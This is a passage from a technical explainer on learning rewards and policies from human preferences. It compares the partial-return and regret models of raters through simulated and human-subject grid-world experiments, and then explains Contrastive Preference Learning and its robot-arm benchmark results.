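The team also used Kendall's τ, a correlation, to measure how closely the ranking of segment lengths matched the ranking of success rates. τ is 1 if longer segments always do better and averages 0 if length makes no difference.

| Model | Rater's mistakes | Mean τ | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | None | 0.80 | 0.016 |
| Partial return | Logistic | 0.51 | 0.016 |
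| Regret | None | 0.25 | 0.219 |
| Regret | Logistic | 0.47 | 0.016 |

The repeated p-value of 0.016 is the lowest this test can give with seven dataset sizes, so a weak but consistent effect would produce the same value as a strong one. On the team's plots, the improvement for partial return was large without mistakes and modest with them, while the improvement for regret was too small to see.

The convergence makes sense because about half of all random 20-step segments in the corridor reach the goal, compared with a sixth of three-step segments, and once a segment reaches the goal, partial return no longer leaves out any future reward. Knox and colleagues suspect that longer segments involve a trade-off for both models, since each label covers more steps but is harder to use.

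A designer who can show raters long clips therefore has less reason to prefer the regret model, at least in small tasks where 20 steps cover most of an episode.

### Segments that end early

Some random segments reach the destination or a failure cell before their third step, and the program gives the remaining steps a reward of 0. This is the fix described earlier for constant shifts in the reward. The main experiment included such segments, so partial return already benefited from this fix.

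When Knox and colleagues removed these segments, the partial return model did worse and the regret model showed no clear change. A badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain this result, because the team tuned the rate separately for each model, with and without the segments, on 30 of the grids and then replaced those grids with new ones for the test.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected human labels on randomly generated segments, and learning with partial return from some of these datasets often failed. They then added 50 simulated pairs to each dataset. In each new pair, one segment reached the destination early and the other didn't end. With these pairs added, partial return produced near-optimal behavior more often on every dataset, while regret performed about as before. Adding 50 well-chosen pairs takes little effort, but the designer has to know that they are needed, and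 the simulated labels came from the true reward.

### Risky cells

Every grid so far had deterministic moves. To test random outcomes, the team built five-by-five grids with one safe cell and one, two or seven risky cells. Entering any of these cells ends the episode. The safe cell gives a reward of 50, a risky cell gives either a high or a low reward with equal probability, and every other move gives a reward of −1. The team used four sets of reward values, with ten grids per set and 3,000 labeled pairs per grid. The table shows in how many of the ten grids each model led to near-optimal behavior.

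| High and low payoff | Average payoff | Regret, with or without mistakes | Partial return, no mistakes | Partial return, logistic mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −50 | −24.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 and −50 | 475 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 and −1 | 49.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 and −1,000 | −450 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Two of the four sets are easy. With payoffs of 1 and −50, even the better outcome is worse than the safe cell, so knowing the order of the rewards is enough. With 100 and −1, the average payoff is so close to 50 that the choice makes little difference.

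The other two sets repeat the earlier gamble with a prize of 11 or 9. The van should take the risk when the payoffs are 1,000 and −50 and avoid it when they are 100 and −1,000. However, a partial-return rater who makes no mistakes gives the same answers in both cases.

The theorem implies only that partial return can't be relied on to get both right. Yet partial return failed in all 20 grids, while a van that always took the risk would presumably have passed in half of them. Perhaps the learned rewards made the two kinds of cell about equally attractive, so the van drove to whichever was closer.

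Logistic mistakes made partial return succeed with payoffs of 100 and −1,000 but not with 1,000 and −50. The rate of mistakes can in principle reveal the size of the gaps between rewards, but a rater comparing a win of 100 with the safe 50 would make a mistake about once in 5 × 10²¹ comparisons, and each dataset had only 3,000. The labels can hardly have contained that information, so the ten successes probably depended on details of how the program fitted the rewards. Regret didn't have to rely on such details, because its labels show directly whether entering a risky cell was a good decision.

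### Learning from the other model's labels

In all of these tests, the learning program assumed the right model of the rater. Knox and colleagues also tested mismatched models in the 100 deterministic grids, using one model to produce the labels and the other to learn from them. Each model learned best from its own labels, and the best of the four combinations was the regret model learning from regret labels. When mismatched, the partial return model learned better from regret labels than the regret model did from partial return labels.

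One-step clips in the corridor show how this can happen. Suppose the learning program assumes that every step has the same reward, and the rater follows partial return. A step right and a step left both earn −1, so the rater chooses between them at random. Under the regret model, this implies that neither step is a mistake. The only reward per step that fits is 0, which makes every policy optimal. The team's procedure breaks ties at random, so the agent would wander and score 0.

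When the rater follows regret but the program assumes partial return, the program learns the optimal advantages instead of the true rewards, provided it can give each action its own reward. Knox and colleagues showed in 2023 that these advantages still produce the right behavior. There is no similar coincidence in the reverse case, where the rater follows partial return and the program assumes regret.

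This is a point in favor of partial return for a designer who doesn't know which model raters follow. Knox and colleagues call the result informative but "not worrisome", because people don't appear to follow partial return. That is reasonable, but people might depart from regret in other ways, and the experiment tested only this one.

The simulated test also covered only complete mismatches, in which every label came from the wrong model. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) examines smaller errors in learning from demonstrations. It proves that even a tiny error in the assumed model of a person can lead to a large error in the learned reward. In its experiments, however, the reward error kept shrinking as the assumed model came closer to the person's actual behavior. If the same is true of learning from comparisons, regret learning could tolerate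 raters who follow the regret model only roughly. Measuring how closely people follow it requires tests with people.

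## Tests with human preferences

Both preference models score a segment using the rater's reward function, so testing them on people requires knowing what reward those people have in mind. In their 2022 study, Knox and colleagues therefore taught Amazon Mechanical Turk workers the rewards of the delivery task and asked them to compare pairs of three-step clips.

### Teaching the task and choosing the clips

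The instructions expressed rewards in dollars and described the goal as getting the best financial outcome for the van. Between instructions, subjects drove the van around practice maps that each taught one or two rules, such as how a sheep affects the van's earnings. They then drove two episodes on the ten-by-ten grid used for the comparisons. After that, each subject judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips by answering left, right, same or can't tell. The team discarded the "can't tell" answers.

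Knox and colleagues designed the task so that bad behavior would be easy to spot but the best behavior would be hard to work out from most cells. The regret model assumes that people can recognize optimal behavior, and they expected subjects to fail to do so at least some of the time. This makes the test more demanding than one in a simple corridor.

The team removed data from 58 of the 143 participants because they scored below 4.5 out of 7 on a quiz about the rules. It also removed data from 35 others who had at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The remaining 50 participants gave 1,812 preferences over 1,245 different pairs of clips.

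This grid has nearly 30 million possible pairs of three-step clips. To choose among them, the team plotted each pair by the difference in the clips' partial returns and the difference in how much the state value rose or fell from the start to the end of each clip. These two differences add up to the difference in regret, so a pair's position on the plot determines which clip each model favors. The team sampled widely across the plot but deliberately included many pairs on which the models disagree.

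This first round produced 1,437 preferences. Learning with the partial return model failed badly on them, so the team collected a second round solely to help that model. Some of the new pairs compared a clip that reached the destination or a sheep with one that reached neither. In others, the two clips ended at different steps.

### Predicting the subjects' choices

If people compare clips only by adding up reward, changes in state value should not affect their choices when partial return is held fixed. Knox and colleagues tested this on the only two groups of pairs with enough suitable data, those in which the first clip's partial return was 1 lower than the second's and those in which it was 2 lower. In both groups, the change in state value correlated with the subjects' preferences (rank correlation of about 0.3, p < 0.0001).

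The team then used cross-entropy loss to measure how well each model used the true reward to predict people's answers. For each of ten splits, it multiplied the reward by a constant fitted to nine-tenths of the data and tested the result on the remaining tenth. The constant adjusts for how noisy people's answers are, so neither model scores worse just because it predicts too few or too many mistakes.

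| Model | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Even odds on every pair | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Three terms with fitted weights | 0.548 |

The last model is the general formula described earlier, with separate weights for start-state value, partial return and end-state value. Its loss indicates how well any formula built from these three quantities could do. Compared with predicting even odds, partial return reduces the loss by half as much as the general formula does, and regret by about five-sixths as much.

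None of the models predicts individual answers very well. The regret model's loss of 0.573 is equivalent to giving every actual choice a probability of 0.56, compared with 0.54 for partial return. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because each "same" answer has a loss of at least 0.693 under any model.

Knox and colleagues also tried adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done, but fitted the chance to the data instead of assuming 10%. To their surprise, this left all three losses unchanged to three decimal places. Perhaps the two filters had already removed most of the people who answered at random.

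### Half credit for a hard start

The fitted weights were −0.18 for start-state value, 0.34 for partial return and 0.32 for end-state value. Dividing them by the largest makes them easier to compare with the two models.

| | Start-state value | Partial return | End-state value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return model | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret model | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to the subjects | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

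Subjects gave the end of a clip almost as much weight as the regret model does, but gave the start only about half as much. Regret subtracts the full value of the starting position, so an agent gets no credit for starting somewhere good. The subjects seem to have made only part of this correction.

Suppose one agent in the corridor takes two perfect steps from cell 6 to cell 4, while another starts in cell 1, steps away from the goal and then steps back. Both have a partial return of −2. The first agent has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 2, so the regret model gives the first a 0.88 probability of being preferred. With the subjects' fitted weights, the probability is 0.49, because the second agent is still next to the goal, which almost exactly makes up for its two wasted moves.

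The low weight on the start may mean that subjects paid more attention to where the van finished. Difficulty in judging state values doesn't easily explain it, because the value of the end state should be about as hard to judge. The weights are averages over 50 people, and the study doesn't report individual weights, so some subjects may have taken full account of the start while others ignored it.

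The weights also show roughly how noisy the answers were. If one clip earns a dollar more than another and the state values are equal, the fitted model gives the higher-earning clip a 0.58 probability of being preferred. The logistic rule with unscaled rewards would give 0.73.

### Rewards learned from the answers

A preference model that predicts choices slightly better doesn't necessarily lead to a better reward function. To test whether it does, Knox and colleagues randomly split the 1,812 preferences into equal sets, learned a reward function from each set with each model, and found the best policy for each reward function. They repeated this with sets of different sizes. As in the simulations, they counted a policy as near optimal if its normalized score was above 0.9.

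| Preferences per set | Number of sets | Near-optimal policies | p, regret against partial return |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 18 | 100 | More often with regret | 0.076 |
| About 36 | 50 | More often with regret | 0.003 |
| About 91 | 20 | More often with regret | 0.007 |
| About 181 | 10 | Always, with both | 0.028 |
| About 362 | 5 | Always, with both | 0.043 |

With 906 or all 1,812 preferences, both models again led to near-optimal policies. The regret model still scored higher on every set of 181 or more preferences, except three of the ten sets in the fourth row, but a designer would hardly notice the difference. So the regret model's practical advantage in this task is that it needs fewer labels.

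The last p-value in the table is slightly too low. It matches the result of a standard approximation that works poorly for small samples. With five sets, the exact test can't give a p-value below 0.0625, even if the regret model does better on all five.

Knox and colleagues also learned rewards with the three-term model and with the version that ignores the start state. At every set size, the regret model produced policies as good as or better than those from both, even though the three-term model had best predicted the subjects' choices.

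The largest difference between regret and partial return came from the first round of data. When trained on all 1,437 of those preferences, the regret model scored 0.999 and the partial return model scored −12.7, far below the score of 0 for a van that moves at random. When Knox and colleagues then restored the rest of the second round and left out only the pairs with clips that ended early, both scores were the same.

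As in the simulations, partial return can rule out constant shifts in the reward only with clips that end early. In the first round, both clips in a pair always contained the same number of ordinary moves. The main comparison gives partial return an advantage because it uses data collected to fix this problem. But the problem is easy to fix once a designer knows about it, so −12.7 does not fairly summarize how the two models compare in general.

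Knox and colleagues also tested the learned rewards on 100 other grids with the same true reward. The two models performed about equally well with rewards learned from sets of 18, 181, 906 and 1,812 preferences. The regret model did better at the other three sizes, and with sets of 91 and 362, the partial return model missed near-optimal performance about twice as often. None of the differences was statistically significant (p > 0.2 throughout), and the team drew no conclusion in favor of regret. The test had little power with large sets, because each set counted as one observation regardless of how many grids it was tested on. In both models, the reward was restricted to six weights on features such as coins and road surfaces. This kept the regret model from learning a separate advantage for each cell, which would not have carried over to a new map.

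### How far the 2022 results reach

The experiment required teaching people the reward, but this gave them an advantage over someone watching an unfamiliar robot. They could estimate state values better because they knew what every object on the map was worth and had driven on the same grid. The instructions also told them to care about the van's final earnings, which gave them good reason to look beyond the end of a three-step clip.

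A comparison does little to distinguish two models that favor the same clip, so it was efficient to collect many pairs on which they disagree. Such pairs would be less common in an ordinary dataset, so the gap between the losses of 0.620 and 0.573 would probably be smaller.

The filters removed 65% of the participants. The sheep filter probably didn't favor either model, because hitting a sheep lowers the return by 50 within the clip, which weighs heavily in both models. The quiz is less neutral, because two of its seven questions asked whether driving into a roadblock or onto brick is ever a good choice, and the right answer was "Yes, in certain circumstances." People who understand that a small loss now can lead to a larger gain later are the most likely to judge clips by more than partial return. A subject could miss both questions and still pass, which limits the effect. Still, the results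 may be more representative of attentive people who think ahead than of online workers in general.

Each move in the 2022 study had a predictable result, so the study supports regret and change in expected return equally. Knox and colleagues wrote in 2023 that regret can account for preferences over outcomes as well as decisions. However, regret needs a different formula for each when results depend on chance.

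### What people do without guidance

In the April 2026 version of their paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report five further experiments. They mainly wanted to change how people give preferences, but each experiment had a control group that was not pushed toward any model. These groups give further evidence of how people choose by default. The team counted how often the subjects' answers matched a noiseless version of each model, which always picks the clip with the better score.

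| Experiment | Subjects in control group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying scores | 42 | 48.6% | 55.9% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% | 68.8% |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | 60.0% | 72.9% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% | 69.9% |

The first row is probably not new evidence, because the team appears to have reused most of the 2022 study's dataset. That control group had 42 subjects in a first round of data collection and 8 in a second, for a total of 50, the same number as in the 2022 study. The second round produced 375 preferences, which add to the first 1,437 to make the 1,812.

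Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues state that they followed the teaching procedure of the 2022 study, and that subjects in every group saw four figures while practicing. One was the opportunity cost of their route, which is its regret. If the 2022 subjects saw the same display, they had practiced with the quantity that the study later tested.

The other three rows avoid this problem. The team recruited new subjects through a different service, Prolific, and during practice showed the control groups only their "score so far", which is partial return. It then asked subjects a neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?" Most of the clips consisted of random moves, and the team didn't select them for disagreement between the models. Regret still matched the answers better by 13 to 15 percentage points.

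The preferences of those 29 people are the best evidence that unguided raters look beyond partial return, but the groups were small and the filters were again strict, excluding 52 of 109 participants in the training and question experiments. Both clips in each pair also began in the same cell, so the start-state value canceled out. The results therefore confirm that people care about where a clip ends, but can't show whether they give too little weight to where it began. Ties may also have put partial return at a disadvantage, because two random clips from the same cell often earn the same reward.

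The new task in the third row involved a spaceship traveling to Earth through asteroid fields, with different rewards from the delivery task. This shows that the result isn't specific to the delivery task, but the new task was also a small grid whose rewards the subjects had just learned.

### Decisions or outcomes

The fifth experiment used the grid with tunnels described earlier, where random exits can make the regret and change-in-expected-return models disagree.

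The control group's answers matched change in expected return 67.8% of the time and regret 65.9% of the time. With ten subjects and at most 500 answers, the difference is no more than about ten answers. Clips in which the van never enters a tunnel involve no luck, and the models make the same predictions for them, so accuracy over the whole dataset reveals little about how people judge the clips where the predictions differ.

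Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried asking different questions, but the resulting improvements in loss were not significant. When they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?", the match with regret fell to 61.2%, though the loss under the regret model improved slightly (p = 0.412). When they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to elicit judgments of outcomes, the match with change in expected return rose to 69.4% and the loss improved (p = 0.876).

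Oddly, the question about outcomes significantly lowered the loss under the regret model. The ten people who heard it may simply have given more consistent answers, since their group had the lowest loss of the three under both models. The result therefore doesn't have to mean that the question made people think about decisions.

People's choices depend on the value of the state a clip leads to, but it is still unknown whether they discount luck when judging a clip. This is a serious gap in the evidence for the regret model in tasks with random outcomes, where its theoretical advantage over deterministic regret comes from judging only the decision.

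### Pushing people toward regret

If people don't follow the regret model closely enough, a designer could try to change how they answer. The most direct method Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested was to display each clip's regret next to it. This raised the match between preferences and regret from 55.9% to 75.8%, even though nobody told the subjects to use the number. The method only works if the designer already knows the reward, so the researchers present it as a proof of concept.

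The second method was to train subjects to calculate a clip's "biggest possible final score", which is its partial return plus the best return available from its end state. For clips with the same start, ranking by this score is the same as ranking by regret. Subjects practiced with feedback, and during the test they were asked which clip had the higher biggest possible final score. The third method changed only the question subjects were asked.

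| Method | Match with regret, control group | Match with regret, after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training on the same task | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Asking about decision-making, no luck involved | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Asking about decision-making, with tunnels | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Only the first two changes significantly affected how well the regret model predicted the answers. Even then, about a quarter of the answers disagreed with the model. The trained subjects had just practiced the calculation and were trying to apply it, so their errors suggest people find optimal values hard to estimate even in a small grid they know.

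The filters complicate the comparison between groups because they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret. The training may have taught people the rules of the task better, as well as a way of judging clips. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that better knowledge of the reward can't explain their results, because no group had the lowest loss under both models in this experiment. This rules out knowledge as the only explanation, but knowledge may still have contributed, since the regret-trained group also had a lower loss than the control group under partial return. The statistical tests also treat each answer as a separate observation, although only ten people remained in each group, so one or two unusual subjects could account for part of a difference.

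Training people on regret in the delivery task had no effect on their answers in the spaceship task. Training them on partial return carried over, raising the match with partial return from 60.0% to 86.3%. The team suspects that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second task was too tiring. On a seven-point scale, the regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for the partial return group. It rated its own skill at the calculation at 4.6, compared with 6.0. Both differences were significant. The control group also already matched regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

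Subjects found the regret rule more convincing than the partial return rule, even though they had trouble applying it. After training on the delivery task, subjects rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned. The average was 6.3 out of 7 in the regret group and 4.2 in the partial return group. In the spaceship experiment, the averages were 6.6 and 4.8.

The effects on learned rewards were less consistent. Reward functions learned with the regret model led to near-optimal behavior more often after the display and after both kinds of training, including in the spaceship experiment, where the answers had not shifted toward regret. The question about decision-making also helped when the result of each move was certain, but with tunnels it helped only in larger datasets. The team judged these differences from plots and didn't test them for significance.

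Rewording the question takes a designer almost no effort, but there is no good evidence that it makes people follow the regret model. Training raters takes about twice as long as an ordinary session. It may be worthwhile if the same raters will label many clips of a task whose rewards the designer can teach, but a designer who can teach the rewards has less need to learn them from raters.

### Evidence from other tasks

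No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison with human raters. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell, Booth and Stone worked on both the 2022 and 2026 studies, which used only grid tasks. Later papers tend to rely on the original result. For instance, Assmus and colleagues cite it as evidence that people care about the end of a segment, but don't test this on people.

Robotics experiments with simulated raters can't fill this gap. For example, *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) uses a program in its main tests that labels clips according to the true reward.

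Results from human-labeled clips of simulated walking robots are mixed. *Contrastive Preference Learning* suggests that one of these datasets may not follow the regret model because a single person labeled it using rules planned in advance.

A direct test on a robot would require raters who have learned a known reward, as well as a good estimate of the optimal advantage of every action they see. In simulation, researchers can get this estimate by training a policy on the true reward and using its value estimates. Teaching people a reward that depends on joint angles and velocities may be harder. In practice, raters also know that a machine will learn from their answers, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their judgments when they believed this.

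## Learning a policy directly from regret-based preferences

The successor-feature algorithm finds a reward function, and the agent must then compute a policy from it. If raters follow the regret model, a program can skip the reward function. The raters' choices depend on the optimal advantage of each action, so the program can fit advantages directly to the comparisons. These advantages give the agent a policy, because the best action in any state is the one with the highest optimal advantage.

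Knox and colleagues tested the simplest version of this idea in their 2023 paper. Their program fits a number to every state and action by minimizing the usual loss, and the agent acts greedily, taking the action with the highest number in each state. A partial-return program fits the same numbers but treats them as rewards and plans ahead to collect as much as possible. This planning can do harm because adding a constant to every number doesn't change how well they fit the comparisons. In the corridor, 1.5 for a step right and −0.5 for a step left fit the raters' choices as well as 0 and −2 do. An agent that treats the first pair as rewards gains 1 from every round trip between two cells, so it paces back and forth forever, while a greedy agent walks to the goal. If the highest number in every state is zero, as it is for true advantages, the two agents behave identically. They performed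 differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids. In 73 of those, Knox and colleagues could predict which would do better from whether the best available loop had a positive total and whether the optimal policy ends the episode. Even when the learned advantages worked well as rewards, learning from them by trial and error had no benefit, since the greedy agent did better from the start.

A greedy agent has to compare all its possible actions. This is easy for a van with four moves but hard for a robot arm, which can move in infinitely many ways. In *Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL), Joey Hejna, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, including Knox, avoided this search by fitting the policy directly. CPL relies on a variant of reinforcement learning in which advantages and action probabilities are two forms of the same quantity.

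### Advantages as log-probabilities

In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent earns a bonus for being unpredictable. For taking action a in state s, it receives

r(s,a) − α log π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability that its policy takes that action, and the temperature α is a positive number that sets the size of the bonus. The log of a small probability is a large negative number, so rarer actions earn larger bonuses. Averaged over the policy's actions, the bonus is α times the entropy, a standard measure of randomness. The optimal policy takes better actions more often but still takes worse ones occasionally.

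Let Q*(s,a) be the best total the agent can expect from taking action a, including all later bonuses but not the one for a itself. In each state, the optimal policy chooses its probabilities to maximize

Σ π(a|s) [Q*(s,a) − α log π(a|s)],

with the sum running over the actions. Moving a little probability from one action to another changes this total in proportion to the difference between their brackets. At the maximum, no such move can help, so the brackets are equal for all actions. The maximum itself is V*(s), and since it is a weighted average of equal brackets, it equals each of them:

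V*(s) = Q*(s,a) − α log π*(a|s).

Rearranging gives the identity behind CPL, which Brian Ziebart showed in 2010:

A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) = α log π*(a|s).

In the corridor with α at 0.83, the optimal policy in cell 3 steps right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1. The advantages of these steps are 0.83 × log 0.9 = −0.09 and 0.83 × log 0.1 = −1.91, compared with 0 and −2 in ordinary reinforcement learning.

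The identity therefore changes what regret means. The best action no longer has exactly zero regret, because the policy doesn't always take it. This can affect comparisons between clips from different states. At a junction with two equally good turns and no other options, each turn has a probability of 0.5 and an advantage of −0.58. The model therefore predicts that a step right from cell 3 will be preferred to either turn with probability 0.62, whereas the ordinary regret model would predict 0.5 because both actions are optimal. Lowering the temperature reduces this discrepancy. The 2022 experiments with human raters measured ordinary regret, so they are only indirect evidence for this version.

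### The loss and one comparison

Replacing A* with α log π in the regret model gives each segment the score Σ γᵗ α log π(aₜ|sₜ). If the rater preferred σ₁ to σ₂, the loss for that pair is

loss(π) = −log logistic( Σ γᵗ α log π over σ₁ − Σ γᵗ α log π over σ₂ ).

The only unknown in this formula is the policy. The program adjusts the policy to lower the loss, much as it would train an image classifier, without simulating experience or estimating values. The method is "contrastive" because each adjustment makes the actions in the preferred segment more likely relative to those in the rejected one.

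Suppose a rater compares two one-step clips from cell 3 and prefers the one that steps right. If the current policy steps right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1, the clips' scores are −0.09 and −1.91. The predicted probability of the rater's choice is logistic(1.82) = 0.86, and the loss is 0.15. A policy that gave both steps equal probability would have a loss of 0.69, so the program would make that policy more likely to step right. If the rater had preferred the clip that steps left, the first policy's loss would be 1.97, and the program would make it more likely to step left.

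A robot arm's actions are lists of numbers, so the policy has to assign probabilities over a continuous range. For their main robotics tests, Hejna and colleagues used a network that outputs one action per state and replaced the log-probability of the recorded action with the negative squared distance between that action and the network's output. The policy then has a low loss if its actions are closer to those in the preferred clip than to those in the rejected one. A clip that matches the policy exactly scores zero, as an optimal clip does under ordinary regret.

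### Why the program needs no separate advantage model

Learning a policy directly is easier than first fitting a maximum-entropy advantage function and then converting it to a policy. The identity π = exp(A/α) holds only if exp(A/α) sums to 1 over all actions in every state, because action probabilities must. A policy satisfies this condition automatically, but a neural network that outputs arbitrary numbers for A won't, and enforcing the condition over a continuous range of actions is intractable.

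This normalization also rules out the shift that kept the agent pacing in the corridor, because adding a constant to every advantage would mean the probabilities no longer add up to 1. CPL therefore doesn't need clips that continue past the end of an episode to determine the constant.

Hejna and colleagues prove that any policy the program learns is optimal for some reward function. One such function is α log π(a|s), where π is the learned policy. Under this reward, an agent that follows another policy, π′, receives α log π(a|s) − α log π′(a|s) for each action. On average this is never positive, and it is zero only if the two policies are the same, so π is optimal. They call this property consistency. It doesn't guarantee that the reward function resembles the rater's, and after only three comparisons the policy may be optimal for a reward that nobody wants.

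### The theorem and its conditions

With unlimited comparisons from a rater who follows the maximum-entropy regret model with logistic errors, CPL recovers the rater's optimal policy. At the lowest possible loss, the policy predicts exactly how often the rater chooses each clip. When two clips differ only in their last action, this rate determines the ratio between the probabilities of the two actions. Since the probabilities in a state add up to 1, the ratios determine them all. In cell 3, if the rater chooses the step to the right 86% of the time, the ratio is 9 to 1, so the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. This argument works for any discount factor, provided the program is given its value. The published proof instead sums over the last action, which is valid as written only without discounting.

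The theorem needs stronger assumptions about the rater than the identifiability proof for ordinary regret, which uses only the order of the segments. In the theorem, the action probabilities depend on how often the rater makes mistakes. If the rater never errs, the loss keeps falling as the probability of stepping left approaches zero, so the program learns which action is better but not by how much.

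### Many policies with the same loss

Real datasets contain far fewer comparisons than there are states and actions, so many different policies can have the same loss. Hejna and colleagues give the example of a single state with three actions, where raters have compared only the first two and split evenly between them. Action probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fit these answers perfectly, but so do 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, because the first two are still equal. The second policy usually takes an action that no rater has seen. For a robot, such an action could lead to a situation that appears nowhere in the data and from which the policy has not learned to recover.

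To favor actions that appear in the data, the team adds a regularizer that multiplies the rejected segment's score by a number λ between 0 and 1. Scores in this example are negative, so a policy that makes both compared actions more likely raises the preferred score more than the down-weighted one. With λ at 0.5 and α at 1, the loss per comparison is 0.88 for the policy that sticks to the two compared actions and 1.43 for the one that favors the third. Without the regularizer, the loss is 0.69 for both.

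The regularization introduces some bias. If a rater chooses one of two actions 90% of the time, the regularized loss is lowest when the policy gives that action a probability of about 0.95 instead of 0.9, however much data there is. The convergence theorem therefore doesn't cover the version of CPL used in the main experiments. The overconfident policy still prefers the right action in this case, and with limited data the bias seems minor compared with the risk of untested actions.

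Each policy also learned to imitate all the clips, good and bad, before the preference loss was applied. This imitation step helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

### What the method still needs

CPL removes most of the extra knowledge that learning through successor features requires.

| Requirement | Successor features | CPL |
|---|---|---|
| Transition probabilities, or a simulator or data to learn from | Yes | No |
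| Reward features, with a reward linear in them | Yes | No |
| A varied set of policies | Yes | No |
| A discount factor | Yes | For clips longer than one step |
| Comparisons that cover the relevant behavior | Yes | Yes |
| Raters who recognize optimal behavior | Yes | Yes |

The discount factor now only weights the steps within a clip. Hejna and colleagues list it as a limitation because it would be hard to explain to raters, and they suggest that a program might learn it along with the policy. In their experiments, they set it to 1. The designer also has to choose α and λ.

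Coverage of the compared clips probably matters more for CPL than for methods that learn a reward. CPL has no reward features to carry what it learns from one situation to another, so it relies on the network to generalize. Those methods can also apply the learned reward to recordings that no rater has compared, and use reinforcement learning to work out which actions lead to good results, while CPL's preference loss uses only the compared clips.

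The assumption about raters is unchanged. CPL spares the program from computing optimal values, but the labels are still supposed to reflect them.

CPL also does not provide a reward function that an agent could use to work out a new policy when the environment changes, such as when a door opens in the corridor.

### Six tasks for a robot arm

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. They first trained mediocre policies, with success rates from 16% to 60% and an average of 44%. They then cut 64-step segments from 2,500 episodes per task and built two kinds of datasets from labeled pairs of segments. The "dense" datasets contain 2,500 segments and every comparison between them, or about 3.1 million pairs. The "sparse" datasets contain 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons, so each segment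 appears once.

The main baseline was P-IQL, which learns a reward function with the partial-return model and then uses it to train a policy with implicit Q-learning, a method for learning from recorded data. A simpler baseline, supervised fine-tuning, trains a policy to imitate all the segments and then only the preferred ones. The table shows success rates averaged over the six tasks, for policies given either object positions or only camera images.

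| Input and labels | CPL | P-IQL | Fine-tuning | Tasks where CPL beat P-IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, dense | 66.6% | 56.2% | 51.3% | 6 |
| Positions, sparse | 67.9% | 63.1% | 51.4% | 5 |
| Images, dense | 64.5% | 61.5% | 53.3% | 5 |
| Images, sparse | 65.4% | 64.9% | 53.9% | 2 |

CPL's success rate varied greatly between tasks. With positions and dense labels, it was 84% for opening a drawer but only 25% for pressing a button. Imitating the best 5% of episodes, chosen with the true reward, averaged 49%, which was lower than CPL's average, so CPL did more than copy the best behavior in the data. CPL also beat PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used to train language models, on five of the six tasks with dense labels, even though PPO collected 3.84 million additional steps of experience.

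CPL's reduction in computation was clearer than its gains in success. With camera images, CPL trained in 10.2 hours on one graphics card, compared with 16.5 hours for P-IQL. CPL used 2.1 million parameters and P-IQL used 9.6 million, because P-IQL has to learn a reward function and two value functions as well as a policy.

CPL's lead over P-IQL was largest with dense labels. Hejna and colleagues think that more comparisons per segment give a contrastive loss more informative pairs. In a separate test with 5,000 segments, more comparisons helped CPL on every task except sliding a plate. P-IQL sometimes got worse, but the team had tuned both methods with 10,000 comparisons and did not retune them. On one task, the loss of P-IQL's reward model rose from near zero to 0.16 when the number of comparisons per segment went from 2 to 16, so retuning might have narrowed the gap.

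The reported success rates are also somewhat optimistic for every method. The team averaged performance over eight neighboring checkpoints and over three or four training runs, then reported the highest point of the resulting curve. This assumes that a designer can tell when to stop training, which would require many trials on a real robot.

### Labels from the regret model itself

A program, not a person, ranked the MetaWorld clips by their estimated regret. The tests therefore show that CPL works when preferences follow the regret model, but they provide no evidence that human preferences follow it.

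To label the segments, Hejna and colleagues trained an expert policy for each task on the true reward until it succeeded every time, with training data that included the segments themselves. They estimated V* for a state by averaging the expert's Q-values over 64 sampled actions, then calculated each segment's regret from its start value, rewards and end value. They had also tried subtracting V* from Q* at each step, using the expert's log-probabilities, and running the expert forward from states in the segment. These methods are equivalent in theory but ranked segments differently in practice, so the team kept the one whose rankings usually agreed best with the others. Regret over 64 steps of arm movement was hard to measure even with the true reward and a fully trained expert, so it is doubtful that a person could judge it accurately by eye.

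The labels did not clearly disadvantage P-IQL. When preferences are regret-based, P-IQL learns an approximation of A* as its reward, and Hejna and colleagues prove that the exact A* has the same optimal policy as the true reward in the maximum-entropy setting too. They argue that these labels should help P-IQL because A* is a highly shaped reward. But they didn't repeat the MetaWorld tests with partial-return labels, which would have shown how CPL performs when its assumption of regret-based preferences is wrong.

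### Human labels for simulated walking

The team tested CPL on existing human labels for two simulated robots, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. Each robot has a "medium-expert" dataset with 100 labels, which mixes mediocre and expert behavior. Each also has a "medium-replay" dataset with 500 labels, which records a policy's behavior during training. Higher scores are better.

| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
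|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |
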